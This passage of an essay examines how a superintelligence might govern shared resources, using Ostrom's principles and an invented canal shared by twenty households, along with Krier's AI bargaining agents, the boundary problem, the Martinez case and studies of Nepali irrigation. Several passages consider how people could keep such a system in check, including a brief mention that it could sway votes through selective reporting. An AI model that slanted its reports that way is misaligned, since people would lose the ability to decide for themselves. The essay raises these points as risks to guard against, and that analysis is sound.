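*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the fullest case that AI could make such bargaining workable. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, wrote it in a personal capacity. He argues that governments regulate from the top largely because millions of people cannot find one another, state their terms and enforce a deal. He wants to give every person an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. If a child in your street has asthma, your agent charges diesel lorries a fee to enter, and a delivery firm's agent pays or chooses another route. When a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, every agent on the way drops its price. For matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would have the agents vote, with equal weight for each person.

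He presents this as a way to strengthen the bottom-up arrangements that Coase and Ostrom described, and he explicitly rejects the idea of a single all-knowing AI. His argument therefore supports a superintelligence that helps households bargain much more than it supports one that enforces rules from above.

Other writers also expect transaction costs to fall. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing them", though his view is not independent of Krier's, since Krier thanks him for comments. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *The Coasean singularity?*, expect dramatic reductions in digital markets, which are quite different from fisheries. Ostrom warned that users who only pursue short-term profit at the market price of fish or water may destroy the resource by doing so. Krier wants bargainers to use prices, but prices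 would protect a fishery only if somebody had first decided how many fish must stay in the sea.

Krier's remedy for holdouts is a bargaining club, in which each owner privately enters the lowest sum he would accept and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that nobody gains by exaggerating because everyone receives the same price. That is plausible when the deal can go ahead without the owners who ask for the most, but it fails when everybody has to agree. Suppose that a farm would pay the twenty households up to 50 each to run a pipe across the canal. Nineteen would accept 20 and one needs 40, so the common price is 40. If that one household claims to need 48, the price rises to 48 and the farm still pays. Fixing the price at 50 beforehand removes the temptation to exaggerate, but then a household that honestly needs 60 blocks a pipe worth 1,000 to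 the farm, even though the households' minimums would total only 440.

Krier adds two more safeguards. People who habitually name absurd prices would lose voting weight or pay a regular fee in proportion to what they claim, and a coalition that vetoes a project would have to compensate the people who lose by it. At 5 per cent a year, a household that claims 400 would pay 20. The fee would probably discourage bluffing, but it would also charge a family that really does value its stretch of canal at 400, and a household that never consented to the fee would no longer have a full veto. Someone must have the power to impose the fee, and the community then needs a way to keep that power in check.

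Krier acknowledges other limits. Before anyone can bargain, a community has to settle whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Krier calls this a constitutional choice and leaves it to law and democratic politics. The choice matters more than Coase's example suggests, because wealth affects what people will pay. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs the money now, and removing transaction costs would only let him do so faster. A commenter on the essay, which the Cosmos Institute published, added that AI agents may differ in ability more than people do, and that the rich would have the better ones. Krier proposes public funding so that everyone has a basic agent.

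Bargaining cannot prevent some harms. Nobody can buy off a person who intends to release a pathogen, so Krier's scheme of nested layers keeps a state that enforces contracts, protects basic rights and forbids certain actions outright.

He also acknowledges a problem he attributes to the economist Daron Acemoglu. A ruler can promise not to abuse his power tomorrow, but no outside enforcer can hold him to the promise. Krier answers that open records and automated audits would make breaking it more politically damaging. Those measures help against a government that fears its voters. The households on the canal might sign an agreement, at no cost, with a superintelligence about when it may act. But if the superintelligence also enforces agreements, they are relying on its good behaviour, or on arrangements made before it took the job. Making contracts cheaper doesn't solve this, so of the six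 rationales, checking power is the one the zero-cost test weakens least.

### When the cost itself is useful

The test so far treats all effort as waste. Another reader of Krier's essay objected that some effort is useful because it shows what people really want or can do. In his example, a carefully written job application used to suggest that the applicant cared about the job. Now that AI can tailor hundreds of applications in minutes, employers find it harder to match people to jobs.

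The same could happen to complaints on the canal. Suppose that bringing a grievance to the yearly meeting takes a day's work, worth 10. Households then raise only what bothers them by more than 10, so the meeting can infer from three complaints about the same gate that something is wrong. If an agent files complaints with no work from the household, every household complains about every irritation, and the number of complaints no longer shows how serious any of them is. The meeting also has the burden of handling more complaints. AI World (2025), discussing the work of Shahidi and his co-authors, expects far more transactions once everyone who can afford an agent has one.

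Krier's agents would use prices to report how strongly people feel, but prices also depend on how much money people have. A rich household can offer more to avoid a mild annoyance than a poor household can offer to save its field from ruin. Requiring a day's effort to complain would be more even, since everyone has the same number of hours, although it would deter a widow with three small children more than a man with grown sons. A community that wanted to learn how strongly people feel without imposing this hardship could allow each household a fixed number of complaints per year. The limit would be artificial and the same for everyone, and each household would still have to decide what it cared about most.

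Effort may also be part of what makes a decision the household's own. Shahidi and colleagues note that people who use agents trade off decision quality against the effort saved. Twenty agents could unanimously agree on a new schedule overnight, each faithfully representing a family that has not thought about it. Whether this is self-rule depends on whether the families can understand what their agents agreed to and would notice if it went against them. Families might be less willing to keep a schedule they had no hand in, just as outside enforcement might crowd out their willingness to cooperate.

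So when a designer eliminates the work a principle requires, the list of reasons for that principle should include any benefits of the work itself. For example, a long meeting can help people find out which household is desperate, even if it is a poor way to divide water.

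## Deciding who belongs and what is shared

Ostrom's first principle calls for clear boundaries around both the users and the resource.

### What the two boundaries do

A boundary on who may use a resource keeps outsiders from taking what members have left by taking less themselves. Cox and colleagues quote Pinkerton and Weinstein, who found that fishing villages limited the catch mainly by keeping outsiders off their fishing grounds. The boundary also makes members bear more of the consequences of what they take, because the people who drain a canal this year will need it next year.

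Deciding who belongs also lets people know whom they are dealing with. In her chapter for Ingram and Hong, Ostrom wrote that users fear being the "sucker" who holds back while others help themselves. A group takes a first step towards trust when it can admit people who accept its rules and refuse those who do not.

The boundary of a resource marks where the rules apply, but drawing it on a map doesn't ensure that people know about it. Ostrom cites a survey of a farming community in a buffer zone of Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve. Almost 80 per cent of the farmers knew nothing about the reserve or its boundaries, even though maps and tourist brochures showed them clearly.

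Critics of the principle say that real boundaries are often less rigid than it suggests. Many African herders have a home territory, a wider area for normal seasons and a fallback area for drought. Niamir-Fuller, whom Ostrom discusses, described zones that neighbouring groups manage jointly and others where access is negotiable. Outsiders may graze there at times, but the home group has priority. Cox and his co-authors point out that several of these critics still want boundaries, but more fluid ones.

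### When the system can trace every withdrawal

Suppose an outsider pumps one turn's worth of water from the canal that twenty households share. He gains 30 and each household loses 3, or 60 in all. If a superintelligence detects this and charges him 60, he has no reason to pump. If the water would save a crop worth 80, he pays the 60 and is 20 better off, and the households lose nothing as long as the money goes to them. The charge stops free riding without a fence or a closed list of users.

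Tracing would also make flexible boundaries easier to manage. The system could detect which pastures had received rain, count the visiting animals and notify their owners when the home herd needed the grass. A community that had kept out all strangers because it could not check what they took could then let some in.

But somebody still has to set the price at 60 and decide who receives the money and how much water may leave the canal in total. Ostrom and Edella Schlager divided property into five rights: to enter, to take something out, to manage the resource, to exclude others, and to sell or lease any of these rights. With tracing and pricing, a community could open the first two to anyone, but it would still need to settle who holds the rights to manage and exclude. The membership list would then matter less for deciding who may take water and more for deciding who makes the rules.

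A superintelligence needs that list in either role, to know whose rules to enforce or whom to defer to. Paying outsiders may also contribute less than members do. For example, a stranger who buys water from a Philippine *zanjera* has not promised to help rebuild its dam. This part of the argument is theoretical, because none of the field cases involved a commons open to anyone who paid a perfectly measured price.

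### Whose votes count

Suppose the twenty irrigators vote 12 to 8 to take more water from the river. Fifteen households downstream would be worse off, and all of them object. If they vote too, the proposal fails 12 to 23. A superintelligence that deferred to "the community" would therefore decide the outcome by choosing which group to call the community.

Letting the households vote on who may vote does not help, because each electorate would confirm its own membership. If everyone votes on admission as they would on the water, the twenty keep the fifteen out by 12 to 8, and the thirty-five let them in by 23 to 12. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. According to Arrhenius in *Democratic Boundary Problem*, very little had been written about it before Robert Dahl and Frederick Whelan took it up in the 1980s.

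Four ways of drawing the line give different answers on the canal.

| Who gets a vote | On the canal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Present users | The twenty households with gates | People whom the users have shut out, or whose water they take, have no say |
| Everyone affected | All thirty-five households, and perhaps those who buy their crops | The list changes with each proposal and may have no end |
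| People with a historical claim | Families whose ancestors dug the canal, including those who have left | Accounts of the past conflict, and newcomers who need the water have no say |
| People who identify with the community | Anyone who considers themselves a member | People can join to win a vote, unless existing members must accept them |

The philosopher Robert Goodin defended the second answer in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He argued that we usually let people who share a territory or a history vote together because their interests are intertwined. If so, their interests are what matter, and territory is only a rough guide to them.

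But who is affected by a decision depends on what the group decides. If the fifteen downstream households vote and block the proposal, the river stays as it was and they lose nothing. A rule that gave votes only to people the outcome actually affected would then have denied them the votes that protected them. Goodin therefore included everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which gives nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything. Where that is impractical, rules could instead limit what a group may do to outsiders or require it to compensate them.

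A superintelligence would remove much of the practical difficulty, because it could work out whom each proposal might harm and poll a different set of households each time. The circularity would remain, because the superintelligence would need a list of proposals to forecast who might be harmed, and whoever writes that list influences who gets to vote.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then cannot draw boundaries, which was its purpose. The principle can also exclude people, since a household that has stopped farming might lose its vote. And if people's interests entitle them to take part, it is not obvious that everyone should have an equal say.

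That last point can reverse the result again. Suppose each of the 12 supporters would gain 40 from the extra water, while each of the 8 opponents would lose 10 and each of the 15 downstream households would lose 20. The supporters would gain 480 in total and the others would lose 380. If votes were weighted by what each household stood to gain or lose, the proposal would pass although 23 of the 35 households opposed it, and the downstream households would lose 300 in total. If the supporters had to compensate everyone who lost, they would pay 380 and still be 100 ahead. If each downstream household stood to lose 30 instead, compensation would come to 530, more than the supporters would gain, so they would not take the water. Compensation protects the downstream households without giving them a vote, provided somebody can measure their losses fairly.

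*Defining the demos* (2012) rejects Goodin's starting point. It argues that democracy is about people acting together, so having an interest in the outcome is not enough to entitle someone to a vote. It focuses instead on what a group may permissibly do. On this view, the twenty irrigators could keep governing their canal by themselves, but they could not take water that the fifteen depend on.

This suits a superintelligence better than assembling a new electorate for every proposal, because it would only have to measure what crosses the boundary. But every irrigator takes something from the river, so somebody must set a limit. If the twenty households set it, or the system did, the fifteen would again have no say in what concerned them most. Both groups need to agree on the limit, even if ordinary decisions about the canal don't require the agreement of both.

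A narrower test may keep that wider group to a manageable size. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* bases the claim to inclusion on essential interests in self-development and self-determination, and does not treat this claim as a replacement for membership. A family about to lose its drinking water would have such a claim, but a visitor who enjoys seeing the river full would not.

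Another proposal gives a vote to everyone who has to obey the rules. It would include a tenant who works one of the gates and can be fined, even if only his landlord is on the membership list. It would leave out the fifteen downstream, who are not subject to the canal's schedule. *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) concludes that even the best version of this principle has serious difficulties, and that the principle of including everyone affected has to supplement it in any case.

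### Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez

In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court decided a case about the membership rules of Santa Clara Pueblo, an Indian tribe in northern New Mexico that has existed for more than 600 years. Under an ordinance that the tribe's council passed in 1939, the children of a man who married outside the tribe were members, but the children of a woman who did so were not. Nobody could become a member by naturalisation.

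Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo, married a Navajo man in 1941. Their children grew up on the reservation. The trial court found that their daughter Audrey and many others in her position spoke Tewa, the Pueblo's language, and were Santa Claran in culture "for all practical purposes". But the Martinez children could not vote in tribal elections or hold secular office. If their mother died, they would have no right to stay on the reservation or inherit her home.

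Martinez tried for years to change the rule from within the Pueblo. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico in *Martinez v. Santa Clara Pueblo* (1975), she first sought recognition for Audrey in 1946. When her representative refused to raise the matter in the council, she got special permission to speak to the council herself. She and other women in her position formed a committee and secured a meeting of the whole Pueblo, but the rule stayed in place. Mother and daughter then sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which forbids a tribe to deny anyone within its jurisdiction the equal protection of its laws.

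The District Court ruled for the Pueblo. It held that the people of Santa Clara should decide which traditional values to keep, partly because they had to live with the decision every day. It said that overriding them on membership would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit reversed this ruling in *Martinez v. Santa Clara Pueblo* (1976). According to the Supreme Court, the appeal judges thought the rule was too recent, and too poor a guide to who was culturally Santa Claran, to justify the discrimination.

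The Supreme Court reversed the decision again, by seven votes to one, without ruling on whether the membership rule broke the Act. It held that the tribe was immune from the suit and that the Act did not authorise a suit against its governor. The only federal remedy in the Act was habeas corpus, which lets detained people challenge their detention, and Audrey Martinez was not in detention. Congress had considered wider federal review and rejected it. The Court added that a tribe's right to define its membership was central to its existence as an independent political community. Congress could still authorise such suits if tribes failed to uphold the Act.

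Justice White argued in dissent that rights may be meaningless if people have no way to enforce them. The judgment left the Martinezes to seek justice from the tribal authorities they accused, because the Santa Clara council that made the rule was also the court.

Three of the four ways of deciding who belongs would have included Audrey Martinez, because she lived on the reservation, was affected by the rule, and wanted to be recognised. Only the historical claim counted against her, and the courts disagreed on how much weight to give it. The Pueblo's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the ordinance put an existing custom into writing, but also that nothing had been written down before 1935. Even a superintelligence that had read every document would have found no earlier written rule to check the claim about custom against.

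White's objection applies especially to a deferring system. If the system hears complaints only from members, it has already accepted the boundary in dispute. But if it rewrites the membership list, it takes over a decision that the community has a strong claim to make. It could instead hear the complaint, require the community to reconsider in public, and protect specific interests, such as a daughter's right to stay in her home, while leaving membership to the Pueblo.

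Members of the Pueblo voted to change the membership rules more than thirty years after the judgment. This shows that a community can correct itself when a higher authority leaves it alone, but a child refused recognition in 1946 would have waited over sixty years for that vote.

The case applies here only in part. The tribe is a political community older than the United States, so its claim to choose its members is stronger than that of twenty households that share a ditch. The Supreme Court was also interpreting a statute, and Congress could change the result. A superintelligence's decision about who belongs might be final unless people had already set up a body that could overturn it.

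### Signs of a bad boundary

A system that measures every gate could detect when a boundary is causing trouble, and frequent spillovers are one sign. The irrigators can pay for the damage if the fifteen downstream households run short once in ten years, but if those households run short in most rounds, the two groups are sharing one resource, even if the map separates them, and need a way to decide about it together.

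Another sign is that people depend on the resource but have no say in its rules. At the time of the Martinez case, 150 to 200 non-members lived at Santa Clara beside about 1,200 members. Some may have had strong ties elsewhere and wanted no vote, but those who grew up there are harder to regard as guests. Communities can give such people a status between member and outsider. Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title 4 Tribal Membership Chapters 27 28* (2025) sets out how non-members can get permission to live on its land if the community finds them acceptable and they accept reasonable conditions, though this does not help anyone the community refuses.

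A boundary can also include people who never use the resource. About 150 members of Santa Clara lived elsewhere in New Mexico or in 22 other states. Suppose five of the twelve canal households that voted for more water have moved to the city and rent out their turns. If only the households that still farm can vote, the proposal fails 7 to 8.

None of these signs justifies changing the list automatically. A family may be working in the city to pay off the farm, or may have left its field fallow for a year because somebody was ill. The system could report how often each household irrigates and let the members decide how absence should affect membership. It should be slower to defer to the members when someone they have excluded complains, because those who benefit from the exclusion would be judging their own case.

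## Fitting rules to local conditions

Once a community knows who its members are, it needs rules on how much water each may take and how much work each must do. Under Ostrom's second principle, these rules should suit local conditions, and members who benefit more should contribute more. A superintelligence might know the soil better than any farmer, but a farmer won't necessarily think his share is fair just because the superintelligence calculated it.

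Cox and colleagues describe a rule that did not fit local conditions at Dhulikhel, the Nepali forest whose guards answered to the local authorities. The municipality banned all harvesting, though villagers had traditionally gathered leaf litter as bedding for their animals and fallen twigs for firewood. The ban suited neither these customs nor the condition of the forest, and few people obeyed it.

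Proportional shares are common in irrigation. At Huayncotas in the Andes, every farmer works on the canals in proportion to the land he irrigates. Irrigation communities in the Taos Valley of New Mexico allot both water and work in proportion to the land each member owns. In a drought, they divide the water differently so that every member has enough to survive.

Suppose one household has four hectares and owes eight days' work, and another has one hectare and owes two. If there are 50 hours of water, they get 40 and 10. If a drought leaves only 20 hours, the usual rule gives them 16 and 4. If the smaller household needs 8 hours to feed itself, a rule based on need gives it 8 and the larger one 12. The larger household then does 80 per cent of the work for 60 per cent of the water. Sensors can measure how dry the year is, but the members have to decide how dry it must be before the rule changes.

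### Hayek's argument about knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known reason for leaving decisions to people on the spot in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued against central economic planning. He granted that a body of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but people also use knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which steamer is about to sail half empty. Such knowledge cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location or quality. It also goes out of date quickly.

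Hayek therefore wanted to leave these decisions to the "man on the spot". That man also needs to know something about the wider world, and prices give him enough of that information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to learn why.

If fields on a canal need six hours of water on average, that figure doesn't show that one sandy field needs nine. A superintelligence with a sensor in every field could keep a separate record for each one and update it every minute. This would answer Hayek's objection that statistics leave out such local differences.

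Two other parts of Hayek's argument are harder to answer with sensors. He wrote that some knowledge is useful only if the person who holds it makes the decision or gives his "active coöperation". He also described the economic problem as how to serve ends whose relative importance only individuals know.

Hayek saw two ways to use knowledge that is dispersed among many people. A central authority can collect it, or individuals can receive the additional information they need to fit their plans together. A superintelligence could act as that authority or supply that information, so its superior knowledge is not in itself a reason to let it make the rules.

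### Farmers and agencies in Nepal

Nepal has many irrigation systems that farmers built and run, and others run by government agencies, so it is a good place to compare local rules with outside ones. Shivakoti and Ostrom (1993), in *Farmer and Government Organized Irrigation Systems in Nepal*, reported early findings from 127 systems, and colleagues later expanded the database to 229.

Wai Fung Lam made the most systematic comparison, published in 1998. He measured the physical condition of each system, how much water reached farmers at the tail end in different seasons, and how productive the land was. After he controlled for environmental differences, the farmer-run systems did significantly better on all three measures. Ostrom reports in *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* that the larger database confirmed that farmer-run systems performed better.

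In *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal*, a review of the Nepali research, Regmi reports that Lam found a high level of rule-following in roughly half or more of the farmer-run systems, against about a fifth of the agency-run ones. Farmers in the farmer-run systems also trusted one another nearly twice as much. In winter and spring, when water is scarce, three times as many farmer-run systems as agency-run ones got abundant water to the tail end.

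Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, describes Lam's study of more than 100 irrigation systems. Those that farmers had built from mud, rock, timber and sticks had higher yields and grew more crops a year on the same land than agency-run systems did, even though the latter had modern concrete and iron headworks. *Institutions, Incentives, and Irrigation in Nepal* also reports that farmer-run systems did better, especially those without modern works.

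At Chiregad, an American-funded project replaced the works of five farmer-run systems with permanent headworks and cement-lined canals. The irrigation department appointed a new users' committee that included none of the old systems' water managers. All five villages had received adequate water before the project, but only three received it consistently afterwards.

Regmi's explanation is mainly about incentives. Officials with small budgets and few staff had little reason to build lasting relationships with farmers. They tended to write one simple allocation rule for everybody, although the farmers grew different crops on different schedules. They then often neglected to enforce the rule, and farmers broke it, quarrelled and breached the canals. Regmi thinks the farmers' own rules probably worked better because they shared out benefits and costs more evenly.

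The need for upkeep may also have helped the farmers at the tail end of the canal. Ostrom and Gardner (1993), in *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, analysed how these farmers bargain over maintenance with those at the head. If a mud dam needs rebuilding every year, the head-enders need the tail-enders' labour, and the tail-enders can ask for water in return. A concrete dam that needs little labour weakens the tail-enders' bargaining position.

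None of these studies assigned systems to farmers or agencies at random, and Lam's controls may have missed some differences between the sites. Harvests are an imperfect measure of how well rules fit. In Chitwan, Regmi found that farmer-run systems on gentle rivers that flow all year were more productive than those on steep, seasonal rivers, yet farmers on the steep rivers followed their rules more closely.

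The Nepali comparison is good evidence against uniform rules from an overstretched agency, but much weaker evidence against a superintelligence, which could write a separate rule for every canal and would not run short of staff. But permanent works could still affect bargaining. If the superintelligence repaired the canal itself, the head-enders would no longer need anyone's labour, and the community would need a new basis for its shares because nobody would be contributing work.

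### A model in which AI favours the centre

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) examine whether Hayek's conclusion would still hold if AI could do all human cognitive work. Their model has two local managers and a headquarters. One of their examples is a café franchise, but the managers could equally run two canals.

Each manager can put effort into learning about his own canal. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so how much effort he makes depends on what he expects to earn from it, which depends on who owns the canals. If talks with headquarters break down, a manager who owns his canal can still run it, but he is left with nothing if headquarters owns it.

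The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which his effort's value rises when headquarters directs both canals together instead of his alone. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of his effort's value that he could realise without headquarters.

The three parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value. Each party receives the average of what its arrival adds across the six orders in which the three could arrive. In two of these orders, a given manager arrives last, and his effort adds the same amount whoever owns the canals. In one, he arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining three, he arrives before headquarters, and his effort adds something only if he owns his canal.

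Suppose an hour of his effort adds 60 when he works with headquarters on his canal alone. With λ = 2, the hour adds 120 if headquarters directs both canals, and with α = 0.2, it adds 12 if he works without headquarters. If we leave out the two orders in which ownership makes no difference, he can expect the following reward for the hour.

| | Headquarters owns both canals | Each manager owns his canal |
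|---|---|---|
| Headquarters can acquire his knowledge | 120/6 = 20 | 60/6 + 12/2 = 16 |
| Only he can hold his knowledge | 60/6 = 10 | 60/6 + 12/2 = 16 |

In the first row, the manager has more reason to make the effort when headquarters owns the canals. This holds whenever λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is 2 and the threshold is 1.6. When the condition holds, central ownership produces more in total, because it also strengthens headquarters' own incentive to invest. If α were 0.5, the threshold would be 2.5 and the condition would fail, but central ownership might still be better if the gain from headquarters' own investment were large enough.

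The second row represents Hayek's case. Even if headquarters owns both canals, it cannot use either one without the knowledge of that canal's manager. When headquarters has only one manager, the other canal adds nothing, and the gain from coordinating the two disappears. The manager's reward under central ownership falls from 20 to 10, while headquarters' incentive is the same under either form of ownership. Local ownership is therefore better however large λ is.

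Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI moves the economy from the second row to the first. AI makes written records easier to search, extracts know-how that people cannot put into words, and detects patterns that no person could find. Headquarters can then own and copy what only the manager used to know.

AI also increases the number of local operations that headquarters can follow. If there are *N* similar canals and headquarters can follow *K* of them, the condition becomes λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). With 20 canals and α at 0.2, the coordination gain λ must be above 4.9 if headquarters can follow only 5 canals, but only above 1.2 if it can follow all 20.

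Their early evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Such cases show that a centre can take over local decisions with much weaker technology. But the shops shared the aim of selling biscuits. Households on a canal may disagree about what the water is for, and the model does not account for such disagreement because it ranks arrangements by total output.

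Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that favour local decisions. People may keep an advantage in physical skill, in reading others' feelings and in rare situations with little data, and machines may never learn human preferences perfectly. Even an economy run entirely by AI might need local decisions where signals take too long to travel, or where nobody can write instructions for every contingency. The law may require human control, and people may simply want it, for example when a judge passes sentence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

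They also note that if headquarters can pass what it knows to local managers, local control may become feasible where it was not before, although they still expect strong interdependence to favour central control. On the canal, a superintelligence could tell every household when the river will fall and how each schedule would affect the harvest, then let the households choose.

### What the superintelligence might still lack

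People may not form some preferences until they discuss a choice with others. In a drought, a household growing beans may never have considered whether it would give up the crop to save a neighbour's old fruit trees. It may decide only at a meeting, after hearing what the trees mean to him and what others are willing to give up. A superintelligence could perhaps predict the outcome of that meeting. If the prediction were correct, the system would know what the households would choose, but they would still not have made the decision. Announcing the prediction beforehand might also change what they decided.

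Rules can also determine what the system enforcing them learns, because they can give people a reason to hide information. Suppose a household plans to leave half its field unplanted next season. The spare water is worth 8 to the household, for its kitchen garden, and 30 to a neighbour who could plant more. If the system would reassign the water on learning of the plan, the household would lose 8 by reporting it, so it keeps quiet. Sensors will eventually reveal the empty field, but by then the neighbour may have missed the planting season. If the household could instead lend the neighbour the water for 15 and keep its right for the following year, it would gain 7 by reporting the plan.

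A promise that nothing people disclose will be used against them might also help, if they believed it. They might believe it more easily if the advice came from a separate system that could not pass on what they told it. Both remedies are conjecture, since nobody has tried them with an enforcer of this kind.

The households' agreement that their shares are fair is different, because the system cannot discover it before they have reached it. The system could calculate shares by land, labour or need, and forecast which formula most households would accept. But the owner of the larger farm in the drought example might willingly give up four hours after arguing about it with his neighbours, and resent losing the same four hours to a formula he had no part in choosing. The high trust in Nepal's farmer-run systems fits this view, but those farmers also had different rules and enforcers, so the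 comparison cannot isolate the effect of having agreed.

### Who drafts the rule

The superintelligence could write the schedule itself. This would suit technical details that users can easily check, such as how long a gate must stay open to deliver an agreed amount of water to sandy soil. Letting it set the shares would be riskier, because a bad rule might be hard to notice. At Dhulikhel, widespread disobedience was a sign that the ban did not fit. If the superintelligence controls the gates, nobody can disobey, so the community would have to look for other signs, such as many households requesting the same exception, attendance at canal work falling, or harvests at particular gates repeatedly missing the forecast.

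If the superintelligence advises and the users decide, the main danger is that the users approve whatever it proposes. Twenty approvals in a row could mean that the advice was good or that nobody had read it. To find out, the community could sometimes ask for two schedules that place the loss on different households, without a recommendation. If the households cannot choose between them, or cannot explain their choice, they have probably stopped deciding for themselves.

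The users could also write the rule and have the superintelligence report its likely consequences before they vote. They might then knowingly adopt a bad rule. Suppose the superintelligence forecasts that under a proposed schedule, each of the five households at the tail will lose 40 and each of the other fifteen will gain 5, for a total loss of 200 and a total gain of 75. If the schedule passes and the forecast comes true, the households did not lack information. The warning sign is the same five households voting against the schedule and losing every year. The superintelligence can also sway the vote by what it includes in the report, for example if it lists the harvest but leaves out the nights people must spend at the gates. If support shifts when the same consequences appear in a different order, the presentation is influencing the decision.

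This last procedure is the best starting point for setting shares and deciding what counts as a drought, because it gives the households the system's knowledge without asking them to accept its judgement of what is fair. It is too slow for an overnight flood, so the users could authorise the superintelligence in advance to open particular gates for a few hours in a flood, and have it explain its decision at the next meeting.

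## Deciding who may change the rules

The community needs a way to repeal a rule, whoever drafted it. Under Ostrom's third principle, most people who live under the operational rules can take part in changing them. In the cases Cox's team coded, successful communities gave their users this say far more often than failed ones did.

Ostrom (2005) places constitutional-choice rules above the operational and collective-choice rules. Constitutional-choice rules govern who takes part in changing the canal's schedule and how the voting rule itself can change. Whoever controls these rules can determine the result of a vote, as can whoever controls membership.

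### Rule changes as experiments

Ostrom and her colleague Sue Crawford sorted rules into seven kinds. The canal examples here are invented.

| Kind of rule | What it settles | On the canal |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Which roles exist | Member, ditch-rider, chair |
| Boundary | Who may take up or leave a role | Anyone who buys a field becomes a member |
| Choice | What people in a role may, must or must not do | Members open their gates only in turn |
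| Aggregation | How many people must agree | Eleven of the twenty households can change the schedule |
| Information | Who must tell whom what | The ditch-rider reports every theft to the meeting |
| Payoff | What an action earns or costs | An extra turn costs a fine |
| Scope | Which results people may bring about | Nobody may draw the canal below a marked level |

If each of the seven kinds of rule offered only ten options, there would be 10 million combinations. A thousand communities that each tried a new combination every year, with no repeats, would need 10,000 years to try them all. They could not test each rule separately, because the effect of one rule depends on the others. For example, a fine for theft deters nobody if no one reports thefts.

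Ostrom regarded every policy as an experiment that might fail. The people who live with a rule are usually the first to notice when it fails, and having a say in the rules lets them help change it.

Communities usually don't need to search all 10 million combinations, because they rarely start from nothing. They change one rule at a time or copy a neighbour. Only 63 combinations differ from the current one by a single rule (seven kinds of rule with nine alternatives each), so 63 canals could test them all in a year if each tried one. But a community that changes one rule at a time may stop at an arrangement that no single change would improve, even though changing three rules together would.

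A superintelligence could search much more widely. If it simulated one combination of rules per second, it would finish all 10 million in about 116 days, and it could probably rule out most of them without a simulation. So the number of combinations is not a lasting reason to leave the search to the users. But the results depend on how accurately the system models the households, and someone still has to decide which result is best.

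The system could also make real experiments more informative. Suppose weather makes the canal's harvest vary by about 20 per cent from year to year (one standard deviation), and a new schedule would raise it by 5 per cent. To see a gain twice as large as its standard error, the households would have to run the old and new schedules for 128 years each. If the system could account for rain, pests and prices well enough to reduce the unexplained variation to 2 per cent, the households would need to run each schedule for only two years.

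### When people respond to the rules

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a machine-learning conference, argues that a system can fail in society even if it does exactly what its designers specified. The paper calls a system solipsistic if its designers treated the world as fixed, so that it learned from past data as though nobody would react to what it did. In one example, three rival booking systems make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Each system pursues its objective without error, but hundreds of people can't get a table at restaurants that are fully booked yet partly empty.

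In their formal argument, Trivedi and his co-authors split the effect of a more aggressive policy into the gain if everyone else behaved as before and the change caused by everyone's response. If the harm from the response outweighs the direct gain, the policy looks better on past data while its real results get worse. They call such a policy self-undermining.

Suppose past records from the canal show that each hour of water moved to the driest fields adds 10 units to the total harvest. Once households learn that dry fields get more water, some plant thirstier crops and others stop mulching their soil. Let the resulting loss be 2*h*², where *h* is the number of hours moved.

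| Hours moved | Gain expected from past records | Loss from households' responses | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 72 | −12 |

Suppose a system can move at most six hours. If it ignores the responses, it will move all six, predicting a gain of 60 but causing a loss of 12. If it models the responses, it will move 2.5 hours and gain 12.5, the maximum possible.

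This is a serious problem for a system that relies on past data, but the proof does not show that every powerful system has it. The proof assumes that other people's responses hurt the system's results by more than the direct gain. Responses can also help. If the system publishes a reliable forecast of the river, households can plan their planting around it, which makes the forecast more valuable.

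Trivedi and colleagues anticipate the objection that a superintelligence would simply model how people respond, and they give three reasons why it could not do so reliably. The situation would be new, so no past data could show how people behave once such a system is operating. People would also respond to the system's predictions. And there would be too many possible combinations of responses to handle.

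The lack of data would be an obstacle in the first years, but it should shrink as the system observes more communities, unless the communities or the system itself keep changing faster than the system can learn. The number of combinations is a weaker objection. Twenty households with three possible responses each could respond in about 3.5 billion ways, but a forecaster can often predict a total without predicting every part.

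No amount of computing power can entirely remove the effect of predictions on behaviour. Suppose households are more likely to skip canal work if they expect many others to turn up. If the system announces that *f* households will come, 18 − *f*/2 actually do. Announcing 12 would be correct, since 18 − 12/2 = 12, so a public forecast can account for how people respond to it. But if one farmer does the opposite of whatever the system announces about him, no announcement about him can be right. The system could still predict his behaviour in secret, but then neither he nor his neighbours could check the forecast before a decision that relied on it.

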